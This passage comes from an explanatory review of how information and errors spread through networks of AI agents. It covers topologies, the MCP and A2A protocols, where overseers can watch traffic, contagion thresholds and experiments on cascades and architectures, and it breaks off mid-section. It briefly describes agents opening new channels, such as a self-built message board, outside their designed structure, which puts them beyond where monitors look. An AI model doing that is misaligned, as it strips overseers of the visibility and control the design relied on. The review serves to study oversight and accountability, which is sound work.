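# Control of information flow and accountability in large networks of AI agents

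## How agents in a network exchange information, and what it means to control that exchange

A network of AI agents is a group of AI systems that share work by passing information to one another. An agent is a large language model (the kind of model behind ChatGPT or Claude) that a program runs in a loop with tools. It can search the web, edit a file or make a payment, then read the result and take the next step. Developers connect agents because a single agent handles long and varied work poorly. As the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out, the instructions, working text and goals for different parts of a large job begin to conflict.

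When agents divide up work, one agent may build on a fact that another got wrong, and after enough steps it is hard to find where the mistake came in. How information moves between agents therefore affects whether people can predict what a network will do, intervene while it runs, and determine afterwards who is responsible for the result.

### Agents, orchestrators and subagents

Qi and colleagues divide one turn of an agent's loop into steps. The agent takes in an observation, retrieves related material from its memory, reasons about both, makes a plan, picks an action, carries it out through a tool and stores what happened. Memory covers both the text currently in the model's context and an outside database that the agent can search later. *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two. Information from other agents can enter as an incoming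 message, a stored entry or the output of a tool.

An orchestrator is an agent, or an ordinary program, that assigns work to other agents, called subagents, and collects their results. A subagent may have its own subagents, and Guo and colleagues describe systems that create agents during a task, so a designer cannot always say in advance how many agents a system will have.

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant that urgently needs ingredients. With some invented details, the task could run like this. The owner asks for enough tomatoes for the weekend. A manager agent, which acts as orchestrator, queries the stock system, which shows that the kitchen has 12 kilograms and needs 40. It assigns a purchasing subagent to find the missing 28. The subagent requests a price and a delivery time from the agents of three suppliers, compares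 their replies and recommends one supplier. The manager agent places the order and receives a confirmation. It then adds a line to a file shared by all the restaurant's agents ("this supplier delivers before six") and reports to the owner that the tomatoes will arrive on Friday.

Twelve messages, counting the stock query and its answer, and one stored entry come between the owner's request and that last line. The owner sees none of them. If one supplier quoted a price per crate and the subagent reported it as a price per kilogram, the manager agent would act on a wrong comparison with no sign of trouble, because it receives the recommendation but not the original quote.

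### Messages, broadcasts and stored entries

The example contains two ways of passing information. The manager agent sends its assignment to one recipient. The line in the common file is an entry in shared memory, a store that several agents read and write, so it has no particular recipient. Entries in shared memory outlast the agent that wrote them, so an agent that starts up next month can act on the line, though another agent may have altered it by then. A reader can tell who wrote or changed the line only if the store keeps provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and which agents changed it.

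A broadcast lies between the two: an agent sends one message to many agents at once. The number of recipients isn't fixed in the literature. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses broadcasting to mean that an agent sends messages to its neighbours in the network, which may be four agents or four thousand. Broadcast reach is a more useful measure. It is the number of agents that can read a message without anyone forwarding it. A direct message has a reach of one. The reach of an entry in a shared file is the number of other agents with access to the file, whether or not they all open it.

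Agents also learn from one another without messages, by inferring what others are doing from their actions or from changes in the surroundings. Qi and colleagues call this implicit communication. In the restaurant, an agent that watches the stock count fall learns of a sale that nobody reported to it. A rule that covers only messages therefore leaves other channels open, since any file, calendar or database that two agents can access may carry information between them.

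### Four communication structures

A network's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. Routing rules determine which agents receive a given message. Two networks with the same topology can behave quite differently if the orchestrator in one forwards every report to every agent and the orchestrator in the other forwards each report to a single specialist.

Guo and colleagues set out four typical structures. In a layered structure, agents are arranged in levels and communicate mainly within their own level and with the levels directly above and below. In a centralised structure, one agent or a small group coordinates, and the rest communicate mainly through that centre. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025) describes this as a star, with every agent linked to one hub. In a decentralised structure, agents write to each other directly. *AgentsNet* (2025),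 a study of how such agents coordinate, uses a strict version in which work proceeds in rounds and each agent can exchange messages only with its immediate neighbours. In a shared message pool, agents publish messages to a common store instead of addressing them to each other, and subscribe to the kinds that suit their role. This structure comes from MetaGPT, a system whose agents play the product manager, architect and engineers of a software company.

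*A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) still lists the same four structures. Qi and colleagues instead divide structures into centralised, distributed and hybrid. They class MetaGPT, which combines a fixed central procedure with agents that carry out their own parts, as hybrid. Guo and colleagues look at the path a message takes, whereas Qi and colleagues also look at who has the authority to decide. For questions about how information spreads, the path matters more than authority.

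Qi and colleagues write that a central orchestrator keeps planning consistent and routing simple, but limits growth and may become a single point of failure. Distributed networks grow more easily but lack a central view. A network's structure can also change as it runs. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* treats the communication structure as something that changes from step to step, and Qi and colleagues describe a system whose central agent rebuilds the paths between the others as the task requires. A diagram from the design stage may therefore not show which agents were in contact when something went wrong.

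### Two common message formats

Many of these exchanges now follow two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent uses a tool or data source, and Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how one agent delegates work to another. A developer can build any of the four structures with them.

The protocols that agents use affect what an overseer can see. In the July version of the Model Context Protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request sent over HTTP, the web's standard protocol, must name its method and tool in a header. A gateway, a checkpoint between agents and tools, can then allow or refuse the request without opening its contents. The A2A protocol assumes that the other agent is opaque (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The agent that delegates a task gets a card describing the other agent, a task number, the states the task passes through and the finished product,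 but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. For example, a restaurant could confirm that a supplier's agent completed an order without learning anything about the other agents that agent consulted.

### Counting links and readers

A network's structure greatly affects how many links it has and how many agents can read a single message. About 1,200 agents shared the message board that OpenAI's agents built in 2026. If any agent in a network of that size may write to any other, there are 1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2 = 719,400 possible pairs. If one agent serves as a hub, the network needs only 1,199 links, one to each of the others. On a common board, all 1,199 other agents can read each entry.

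| Structure, with 1,200 agents | Links | Reach of one message | What an overseer can watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised, one hub | 1,199 | 1 from an ordinary agent, up to 1,199 from the hub | All messages, at the hub |
| Layered: one top agent, 11 team leaders, 108 workers under each | 1,199 | 1 from a worker, up to 109 from a team leader | 11 links at the top, which carry mostly summaries |
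| Decentralised, every pair open | 719,400 | 1 to 1,199 | No single place; each agent's own record |
| Decentralised, four neighbours each | 2,400 | Up to 4 | No single place, though a message spreads in visible steps |
| Shared message pool | 1,200, one from each agent to the pool | Up to 1,199 | Every entry, and who read it if the pool logs reading |

The layered row assumes that workers deal only with their team leader; links within a layer would add to the count. The 719,400 figure is a maximum, since most pairs in a working network may never exchange a message. An overseer still has to allow for every pair, because the structure doesn't prevent any of them from communicating.

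In these figures, the number of agents and the reach of a message can vary separately. Doubling the network to 2,400 agents raises the number of possible pairs about fourfold, to 2,878,800, while a hub's links and a board's readers only double. In a network of 1,200 agents with four neighbours each, a message can reach 4 agents in the first round, at most 16 by the second and at most 484 by the fifth, so it needs at least six rounds to reach everyone. Each round gives a person or a monitoring program a chance to stop it. On a board with the same 1,200 agents, everyone can read the message as soon as its writer posts it.

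A board is also the easiest place to watch, because all the entries are in one store. If each of the 1,200 agents posts one entry, an overseer has 1,200 entries to read. If each agent reads every other agent's entry, there are 1,438,800 readings, and the entries do not show which readings changed what an agent did next. All traffic passes through a hub, but when the hub is an agent that condenses what it receives, people who watch only its output depend on its summaries. Anyone who wants to know what the workers wrote has to keep the original messages as well.

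### Four aims of control

Controlling the exchange means deciding who can write to whom, which messages go where, how many agents can read an entry, how long the entry stays, who may change it, and what record remains. Developers make these separate decisions for different purposes, but discussions of agent networks often don't distinguish between those purposes.

Performance means completing the network's tasks well without using too many resources. Predictability means people can tell in advance how the network will behave, including how far an error would spread. Oversight means people can see what the agents are doing in time to stop or correct it. Accountability means being able to establish from trustworthy records which agent acted and which person or organisation is responsible for the action.

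The party accountable for an agent's mistake may not be the component that made it. @IT's *「48ドルの返金が4800ドルに」 AIエージェントの暴走を止める、本番運用の勘所*, a Japanese trade-press report, describes a hypothetical case that Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts both MCP and A2A, presented at a conference in Tokyo in September 2026. A customer-support agent owes a customer a refund of $48 but pays out $4,800. The order data correctly held the amount as 4,800 cents, but the model dropped the word "cents" when it called the payment tool, and the tool read the number as dollars. Jones asked the audience whether the team, the software that runs the agent, the model, or the tools and data were to blame. Most chose the team. She answered that the model made the mistake and the team is accountable for it.

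Performance failed here, and so did oversight, since nobody stopped the payment. Accountability held, because the error could be traced to the exact step in the records and the team accepted the consequences. Other combinations are possible. If the team had known from testing that the model drops a unit once in ten thousand calls, it could have predicted the rate of such errors and still missed this one. If three agents sharing one login had paid the correct $48 and kept no logs, performance would have been faultless, but nobody could have shown which agent made the payment. Giving each agent its own identifier would make it possible to show who paid, but would not prevent a wrong amount.

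### The concern about network effects

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) covers many of the worries about large agent networks. It is a technical report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems. The report uses the term "network effects" for the consequences of how individual agents, their connections and the behaviour of the whole network are related. Hammond, Chan and colleagues expect networks to change as AI systems take over positions that people now hold. Networks may grow larger because software is easy to copy, and exchanges may speed up because software acts quickly. Connections may also become denser because general-purpose agents can deal with almost any counterpart.

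Hammond and colleagues describe three ways a network of agents could go wrong. Errors may spread, including errors in the instructions and goals that agents pass down a chain of delegation. The network may rewire itself, for instance if agents come to prefer other agents to people as partners, and gradual changes in its connections may then cause a sudden change in how the whole network behaves. Finally, many agents may fail in the same way at the same time because they run on the same few underlying models. In each case, an agent that works as intended when a developer tests it alone can still contribute to serious harm in the network. Hammond and colleagues therefore want researchers to monitor whole networks as well as single systems, and to track how often agents interact, where they cluster and which of them become central. They also list the diffusion of accountability and liability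 for harms from multi-agent systems as an open problem.

Most of this is argued by analogy with power blackouts and stock-market flash crashes, but a small experiment tested how errors spread. GPT-4, a model from 2023, wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5, an older model, then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and answered the questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent at the start to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite.

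The test shows that small losses add up along a chain even when nobody intends harm. The size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems, because the models are old and the prompts encouraged them to drop detail. Each rewrite after the first was based on the previous version, whereas a real network could give every agent the original article. The test also had no large population and no broadcast, since each version went to only one reader. It measured the effect of passing a text on repeatedly, and the result would be the same in a much larger network.

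## Mathematical models of how messages and errors spread

The rewriting experiment followed one text along one chain. To model networks in which many agents pass messages in many directions, researchers borrow mathematics from the study of epidemics. They usually start with the susceptible-infectious-susceptible (SIS) model, which describes diseases that people can catch more than once. *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks* (Cantwell and Moore, 2025) sets out its standard form. Applied to agents, the model tracks a single error, such as a wrong price, and each agent either holds the error or doesn't.

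### The spreading threshold

In the model, an agent that has the error passes it to each contact that lacks it at a passing rate of b per hour. The agent drops the error at a correction rate of d per hour, so it keeps the error for 1/d hours on average. It can then pick up the error again.

Let pᵢ be the probability that agent i holds the error. This probability changes at the rate

b × (1 − pᵢ) × (sum of pⱼ over all contacts j of agent i) − d × pᵢ

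The part with b covers new arrivals, and the part with d covers corrections. The formula is a mean-field approximation. It replaces each contact's actual state with the probability that the contact holds the error, and it treats the contacts as independent.

While the error is rare, 1 − pᵢ is close to 1 and drops out. The rest of the equation depends on the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for each agent, containing a 1 where two agents are linked and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying a list of the agents' probabilities by this matrix replaces each agent's value with the sum of its contacts' values. For certain lists, this multiplies every value by the same factor. The largest such factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ. Early on, the error therefore grows at the rate bλ and shrinks at the rate d, so it persists if b/d is greater than 1/λ.

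If every agent has the same number of contacts, λ is simply that number. For a hub with 999 spokes it is the square root of 999, about 31.6. (Give the hub the value 31.6 and each spoke the value 1. The hub's contacts then add up to 999, which is 31.6 × 31.6, and each spoke's only contact has the value 31.6.)

| Wiring | λ with 1,000 agents | Threshold for b/d | Threshold with 2,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
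| Every agent linked to every other | 999 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| One hub with spokes | 31.6 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| Ring, two neighbours each | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a network has 1,000 agents, and each corrects an error after one hour on average. If the agents form a ring, the error persists only if each link passes it on more than once every two hours. If they all connect through one hub, once every 32 hours is enough. If every agent writes to every other, once every 999 hours (about six weeks) is enough. Doubling the number of agents roughly halves the threshold rate in the fully linked network but doesn't change it in the ring. In this model, adding agents makes an error harder to remove only if it also gives some agents more contacts.

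These thresholds are approximate because contacts are not independent. An agent that has just picked up the error got it from a contact that probably still holds it, so that link can't spread the error for now. The mean-field threshold is therefore too low, especially where agents have few contacts. In a random network where every node has three links, the formula gives 1/3, but Cantwell and Moore found about 0.545 numerically. A better approximation, which treats each pair of neighbours exactly, gives 1/(k − 1) instead of 1/k when every agent has k contacts. This barely changes the threshold for 999 contacts but doubles it for the ring, from 0.5 to 1.

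The approximation is conservative. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014) gives 1/λ as a lower bound on the threshold of the exact model. An error dies out if b/d is below that value, and may still die out if b/d is somewhat above it. Azizan Ruhi, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi (2016), in *Improved Bounds on the Epidemic Threshold of Exact SIS Models*, note that the bound is loose for some networks, including a hub with spokes. They also point out that the only state the exact model can never leave is the one in which no agent holds the error. Every error in a finite network therefore disappears eventually. An error that "persists" lasts for a time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, which for 1,000 agents can be far longer than anyone would run them.

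### Dividing a fixed amount of attention

These results assume that a link passes on as much when an agent has 999 contacts as when it has two. That is doubtful for an agent that can read only a limited amount of text. Suppose instead that each agent has a fixed amount of attention, a, and divides it equally among its contacts. Each link then carries a/999 in the fully linked network and a/2 on the ring. In both, an agent's links add up to a, and the largest eigenvalue is a. In the hub-and-spoke network, each spoke gives all its attention to the hub and the hub gives each spoke a/999, so the largest eigenvalue is again a. The threshold is therefore a/d = 1 in all three networks, whether they have 1,000 agents or 2,000.

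Gómez, Arenas and colleagues (2009), in *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks*, derived the same result when the sender rations contacts. If a carrier contacts one randomly chosen neighbour per time step, the threshold equals the recovery rate on every network. They also computed cases between one contact per step and contact with all neighbours, using a network of 3,618 airports. With few contacts per step, the disease spread only moderately even at high passing rates. With about a thousand, it spread almost as much as when carriers contacted every neighbour.

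For AI agents, the software around the model largely decides which version applies. If a program puts every incoming message into the agent's context, the passing rate per link may stay the same as links are added. If it shows the agent ten randomly chosen messages per turn, each extra contact makes the agent less likely to see messages from the others. Posting to a shared board takes the same effort whether one agent reads the post or 1,199 do, so only limits on what the readers take in can hold the error back.

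### Networks that are both reliable and resistant to contagion

Cutting links between agents can limit the spread of errors, but it also removes links that agents use to check one another's answers. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) ask when a network can have enough links for checking but few enough to contain an error.

The model tracks one false claim and assigns each agent one of four states. The agent has not encountered the claim, has received it but not repeated it, asserts it or passes it on, or rejects it and still has access to the correction. An agent can lose the correction and become susceptible again. An observer can assign all four states from the messages, without guessing what an agent believes.

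Their invasion factor, R, is the average number of new spreaders that one spreader produces while the claim is still rare. In the simplest case, R = q × τ × λ, where q is the probability that an exposed agent goes on to spread the claim and τ is the total exposure that one link delivers while its sender is spreading the claim. The product qτ corresponds to b/d above, and the claim takes hold if R is greater than 1.

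For reliability, Niu and colleagues use a majority vote. Each agent combines its own answer with one answer from each contact, and every answer has the same independent chance of being correct. A target for accuracy then sets a minimum number of contacts, k*. If all agents have the same number of contacts, k, the network meets both requirements when

k* ≤ k < 1/(qτ)

If qτk* is 1 or more, no network can meet both the accuracy target and the limit on spread. In the paper's example, 32 agents each answer correctly 65 per cent of the time on their own, the target is 90 per cent, and τ = 0.12. Each agent then needs at least 16 contacts (k*). If one in three exposed agents spreads the claim (q = 1/3), any number of contacts from 16 to 24 works. If two in three do, the upper limit falls to 12.5, below the minimum of 16, so no suitable network exists. If only one in six does, the network is safe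 even when every agent is linked to every other.

Neither limit depends on the number of agents. With 3,200 agents instead of 32, the formula still allows 16 to 24 contacts each, whereas an open board would give each agent 3,199. The upper limit assumes that every link delivers the same exposure. When Niu and colleagues instead give each sender a fixed budget to divide among its recipients, R is the same however the agents are connected, so adding contacts does not increase early contagion.

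They checked the formula with 21,000 simulated runs on 32 agents, counting an outbreak when at least seven agents had spread the claim. Outbreaks became more common gradually as R rose, with no sharp change at the threshold. With one exposed agent in three spreading the claim, outbreaks occurred in 4.6 per cent of runs at 16 contacts, where R is 0.64, and in 19.6 per cent at 30 contacts, where R is 1.2. Some outbreaks therefore happened below the threshold, and most claims in these runs died out even above it. The simulations with a fixed sender budget also showed a limit of the theory, because the share of outbreaks ranged from 15.8 to 28.2 per cent depending on the number of contacts, even though R was always 1.2. The way agents are connected can thus affect how far a claim spreads even where it doesn't affect whether the claim can take hold.

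In a small test with real agents, six instances of the model grok-4.3 worked on 36 invented two-choice tasks, and the experimenters planted a false answer with one instance. As they raised each agent's number of contacts from two to four and then five, the average number of immediate neighbours that accepted the false answer rose from 0.67 to 1.33 and then 1.67, in each case one third of those exposed. In the 12 tasks that they ran to the end, the false answer reached 20 per cent of the other agents when each agent had two contacts, and 33 per cent when each had four or five.

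The one third comes from the design, however, because two of the six agents' own sources scored below the false report. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own source and a score of 0.80 for the false report. In all 420 decisions, the model chose the claim with the higher score, or answered that it was unsure when the scores were equal. The experiment confirms that more exposures produce more acceptances when the chance per exposure stays fixed. It doesn't measure how readily an agent accepts a false claim without a displayed score. Niu and colleagues also did not test the reliability half of their condition on agents.

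### Measured responses and tipping points

These models assume a passing rate. Researchers can measure it for language model agents by putting the same agent in the same situation repeatedly. Baumann and Starnini (2026) did this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* for agents that decide whether to share a social media post.

The simulated networks had 1,000 agents, all running on the small open model mistral:7b. Two of the networks had random links, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. In the other kind of network, most agents had three to five contacts, but a few hubs had up to 155. The experimenters picked some agents at random to share a post at the start. Any agent with a contact who had shared the post then saw it, along with the number of its contacts that supported it (for example, 2 out of 10), and answered yes or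 no to sharing it. An agent that declined got another chance whenever more of its contacts shared. An agent that shared could not withdraw the post, so this process has no correction rate.

Such a process can have a tipping point. In the SIS model, a single carrier can start a lasting spread if the rates are above the threshold. Here an agent often needs several of its contacts to share before it does, so the outcome also depends on how many agents share at the start. Baumann and Starnini define the tipping seed as the initial fraction of sharers at which the resulting cascade of sharing reaches at least half of all agents.

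To predict it, they first queried single agents. For every relevant number of contacts, k, and every number of sharing contacts, m, they asked the model 200 times and recorded how often it agreed. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts were sharing, it agreed at most 1 per cent of the time. When 20 of 100 were sharing, the same proportion, it agreed between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post.

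For one model on one task, the measured behaviour fell between two versions of the spreading model. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share when about 30 per cent of them, or roughly six, had shared. With 152 contacts, the threshold was 8 to 12 per cent, or 12 to 18 contacts. The number would have stayed the same if agents simply counted sharers, and the proportion would have stayed the same if they divided their attention equally among contacts. Baumann and Starnini cite mixed evidence for people too. Highly connected Twitter users were less likely to pass on any given message, while the proportion of contacts that Skype users needed before adopting a product seemed not to depend on how many contacts they had.

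An agent gets a new chance to share each time another of its contacts does, so its total probability of having shared is 1 minus the probability that it declined every time. If it agrees with probability 0.2 when one contact has shared and 0.5 when two have, its total probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. To go from single decisions to whole networks, Baumann and Starnini put these totals into an existing mean-field theory of cascades, which requires only the distribution of contacts in the network. The table gives the tipping seeds they calculated. The figures in brackets are the average error in the predicted cascade size, in percentage points of all agents, when they used one average response for everyone and ignored the number of contacts.

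| Post | Random, 2 contacts on average | Random, 5 contacts on average | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 21.4% (12.6) | 10.2% (10.8) | 6.1% (19.0) |
| "Migration must be stopped." | Not reached by 30% (7.5) | 21.1% (7.2) | 13.3% (36.3) |
| "The police should be defunded." | 18.7% (1.3) | 13.5% (6.8) | 9.9% (29.6) |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.6% (18.2) | 5.8% (3.6) | 4.4% (14.8) |

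Ignoring the number of contacts hurt predictions most in the network with hubs. There, using the average response gave a predicted tipping seed of 1 per cent or less for every post, when the correct values were between 4 and 13 per cent. Part of this error arose because the average gave each number of contacts equal weight, so the 11 per cent of agents with ten or more contacts supplied 94 per cent of the average. Weighting each number by how common it is lowered the mean error from 14 points to 9, and weighting it by how often a cascade reaches agents with that many contacts lowered the error to 7.6.

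The error also changed direction. For the post about guns, one sharer among three contacts persuaded an agent 82 per cent of the time, compared with at most 23 per cent for the other posts. Averaging the responses obscured this, so the prediction missed a cascade that did happen in the sparsest network, where most agents have only a few contacts. A developer therefore can't fix such a prediction with a standard correction for the type of network. Measuring the response in one large group, as earlier studies had done, usually gave even worse predictions. That response produced a cascade from the smallest seed in every case when applied as a proportion, and almost no spread when applied as a count.

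Predictions from responses measured in context came close to the full simulations, in which every agent queried the language model. In the random network with five contacts, the simulated tipping seeds ranged from 5.9 to 20.6 per cent, compared with a predicted range of 5.8 to 21.1. With hubs, they ranged from 5.6 to 14.7 per cent, compared with a predicted 4.4 to 13.3. The largest relative error was for the post about guns in the sparsest network, where it tipped at about 3 per cent instead of the predicted 1.6. The post about the police spread somewhat earlier than predicted from the measurements, and in both random networks its result was closer to the prediction that ignored contacts.

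Baumann and Starnini expected good agreement because their agents had no memory, shared one model and one prompt, and saw only the post and two numbers. Each decision was in effect a random draw with probabilities the experimenters had already measured, which limits what the agreement proves. The failure of the simpler responses is the more useful result because it occurred even under these easy conditions.

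On networks where every agent had seven contacts, using the average response produced no error. The error grew to between 17 and 30 points as the experimenters rewired the links to make the number of contacts more unequal. Measuring responses for up to 155 contacts took about two million queries per post. On a board where 1,200 agents all read one another, each agent has 1,199 contacts. The same measurement there would take about 240,000 queries per post, at 200 for each possible count. In this respect, a large, uniform network can be easier to predict than a smaller one with a few hubs, provided that its agents really do read everything.

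### Predictors calculated from the wiring alone

Measuring responses takes a lot of computation, so it would help if developers could compare designs using the wiring diagram alone. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested three predictors based on the diagram against agents running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The agents updated a small record with three fields over 12 steps, in 100 trials for each of three designs. In the chain, 12 agents worked one after another. In the star, four agents made proposals at each step and a judge combined them. In the mesh, four agents criticised one another's proposals and then voted.

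For each design, Parks and Alharthi calculated a matrix that adds up direct and indirect influence between agents and discounts each further step by a tenth. They took three numbers from it. The spectral radius, the size of the largest eigenvalue, should indicate how errors grow. The spectral gap, the distance between the two largest eigenvalues, should indicate how fast agents come to agree. The condition number, a measure of how strongly the matrix can magnify a small change, should indicate sensitivity to a disturbance.

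The condition number correctly ranked the designs from least to most sensitive as chain, mesh and star. But the chain and mesh had similar average deviations (238 and 247, each with a standard error of about 20), so only the star was clearly different. The spectral gap correctly ranked the chain last for agreement but reversed the order of the mesh and star. The spectral radius failed to predict accumulated error, as it was lowest for the chain, which accumulated the most in the trials (2,094, compared with 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star).

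The reason for that failure matters for every model in this section. The spreading threshold concerns an error that enters once and then circulates. A chain has no loops, so an error can't come back, and the chain is safe by that measure. But each agent in the chain also makes small new mistakes and passes them on, as the models did in the rewriting experiment. In the star and the mesh, four agents work on each step, and some of their mistakes cancel out. If the mistakes are independent, averaging across four agents should halve the error, so the chain's error should be twice that of the other designs. It was 1.7 to 1.8 times as large, which is fairly close to that prediction.

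Parks and Alharthi multiply the spectral radius by a factor for this averaging effect and write that the corrected predictor ranks the chain as worst, in line with the trials. But their formula still ranks the chain as the safest design. The chain has a spectral radius of 1 and no averaging, so its score stays at 1. The star and the mesh have a spectral radius of 10, and averaging over four agents lowers their scores only to about 5. Averaging alone accounts for the chain's larger error, but it doesn't distinguish the star from the mesh. The condition number's correct ranking is also weak support, as Parks and Alharthi acknowledge, since a random ordering of three designs would be correct one time in six. The designs also differ in more than their wiring, since the star has a judge and the mesh has a round of criticism and a vote.

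### Changing messages, new links and shared mistakes

All these models assume that a message stays the same as it spreads, but an agent that retells a claim may shorten it, strengthen it or drop a qualification. These changes alter the passing rate, and may alter the correction rate too, because a check that looks for the original wording can miss the new one. Baumann and Starnini's results suggest how much this could matter. "Migration must be limited" and "Migration must be stopped" differ by one word, yet in the random network with five contacts on average, the tipping seed was 10.2 per cent for one and 21.1 per cent for the other. They did not let agents reword posts, so their results don't show whether retelling would make a cascade more or less likely.

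The connections between agents are also fixed in all of these models, so a threshold calculated from the network's design is valid only while the agents keep to that design. Agents with access to files and tools can open new channels, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026 when they built their own message board. Suppose 1,000 agents in a ring begin to read and write a common file. Each can now reach the other 999, and if they read everything, the threshold for b/d falls from 0.5 to 0.001. A passing rate that was well below the old threshold could then be hundreds of times too high, even though no agent has changed how it handles a single message.

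Copies of one model are a particular problem for the reliability calculations. Niu and colleagues assume that votes are independent, and the averaging in Parks and Alharthi's star and mesh depends on the same assumption. Suppose every copy of a model has the same false belief on 15 per cent of questions. A majority vote among copies can then be right at most 85 per cent of the time, whether there are 16 contacts or 16,000. Adding links could not meet the 90 per cent target in the example above, but it would increase the risk of contagion.

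Shared mistakes can also look like contagion. If 1,000 copies of an agent misread the same instruction, all of them will hold the same error within minutes, although none received it from another. Someone who estimated a transmission rate from these errors would find it dangerously high and might start cutting links, which would not prevent the error. Distinguishing shared mistakes from contagion requires running the same agents on the same task with and without their links. Experiments that compare architectures can include this test.

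## Controlled experiments on routing and the number of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran agents with and without links on the same tasks. They kept the tools and prompts the same and varied only the model and how the agents were connected.

### Five architectures on six tasks

The baseline was a single agent. In the independent design, three agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator divided the task among three subagents and checked their results, for up to five rounds. In the decentralised design, three agents debated for three rounds, and each read what the other two had written. The hybrid design combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between subagents.

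The tasks came from six benchmarks. Agents had to find facts scattered over several websites (BrowseComp-Plus), answer questions a junior financial analyst would get (Finance-Agent), craft objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft), do office tasks such as scheduling and email (Workbench), fix real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) and operate a computer through typed commands (Terminal-Bench). Kim and colleagues tested each of the five designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four of the benchmarks and eight models on the other two, for a total of 260 configurations. Every design could use the same amount of reasoning text, on average 4,800 tokens per attempt (a token is a word or part of one), so the agents in a team had to share what a single agent could use alone.

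| Design | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Overall, the three linked designs did about as well as one agent, but the results varied widely by task. A single agent solved 34.9 per cent of the finance questions, and a centralised team solved 63.1 per cent. A single agent solved 56.8 per cent of the Minecraft tasks, a centralised team 28.2 per cent and independent agents only 17.0 per cent.

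Records of individual runs suggest that the difference depends on how naturally a task divides. To craft a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the stone and finishes in three turns. The centralised team gave one subagent the recipe and another the inventory, although any agent could get both at once. It then used its budget on messages about them. A finance question divides more naturally because one subagent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations.

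Kim and colleagues conclude that a team rarely helps once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The statistical support for this is weaker than they claim. The regression term for this effect, which combines the single agent's success rate with the number of agents, is significant in the ordinary analysis (p = 0.004), but not once they account for similarities among results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The single agent's success rate on its own remains significant after their corrections, but it shows only that teams do better on tasks that one agent also does well. More direct support comes from the software and command-line tasks, where the rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. However, each combination had only 20 tasks, so a single agent that scored high by luck would make the teams look worse than they are.

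The regression is also a weak predictor of how many tasks a given network will solve. It explains 37.3 per cent of the variation in held-out configurations, while a version with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0 per cent. The full regression is better at ranking designs, and picked the best one in 87 per cent of held-out cases. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) objects that the regression doesn't separate the size of a task from the architecture used on it.

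### Two definitions of error amplification

Kim and colleagues define error amplification in two ways. The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. They report values of about 1.1 to 1.3 for teams, somewhat higher than the overall success rates in the table imply. The ratio depends heavily on the task. For the centralised team, it is 0.57 on the finance questions and 1.66 in Minecraft.

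The better-known figures, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a centralised team, come from the trace-level definition, which measures the extra work that coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues estimate this work from the tokens in each run's trace. The figure of 17.2 doesn't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agent failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks, so no design could have failed more than 1.87 times as often.

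The 17.2 figure also does not measure how errors spread between agents, because independent agents send each other nothing. When Kim and colleagues sorted errors by type, they found no coordination failures among these agents. They attribute the high figure to the agents' outputs being joined without any check. They also calculated one value per design and applied it to all six benchmarks, and in their regression the value on its own had no significant relationship with success.

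The error types are more informative. A single agent left out an established fact or relationship in 15.8 to 25.2 per cent of cases. Independent agents did so in 24.1 per cent, decentralised teams in 11.2 per cent and centralised teams in 8.3 per cent. Contradictions followed the same order, at 16.8 per cent for independent agents, 11.5 per cent for decentralised teams and 9.1 per cent for centralised teams. Independent agents made these mistakes about as often as a single agent did, and linking them reduced the rate. In teams of three, messages corrected more of these errors than they spread. The extra channels in hybrid teams led to more misread messages and conflicting assignments, which Kim and colleagues found in 12.4 per cent of cases, against 1.8 per cent for centralised teams.

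### The coordinator as a check and as a weak point

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) explains the coordinator's benefit with a short model. Suppose n agents handle separate parts of a task, each makes an error with probability p, and the whole task fails if any error goes uncaught. Without a check, the task fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. If a coordinator catches a share d of the errors, each part has an uncaught error with probability p(1 − d).

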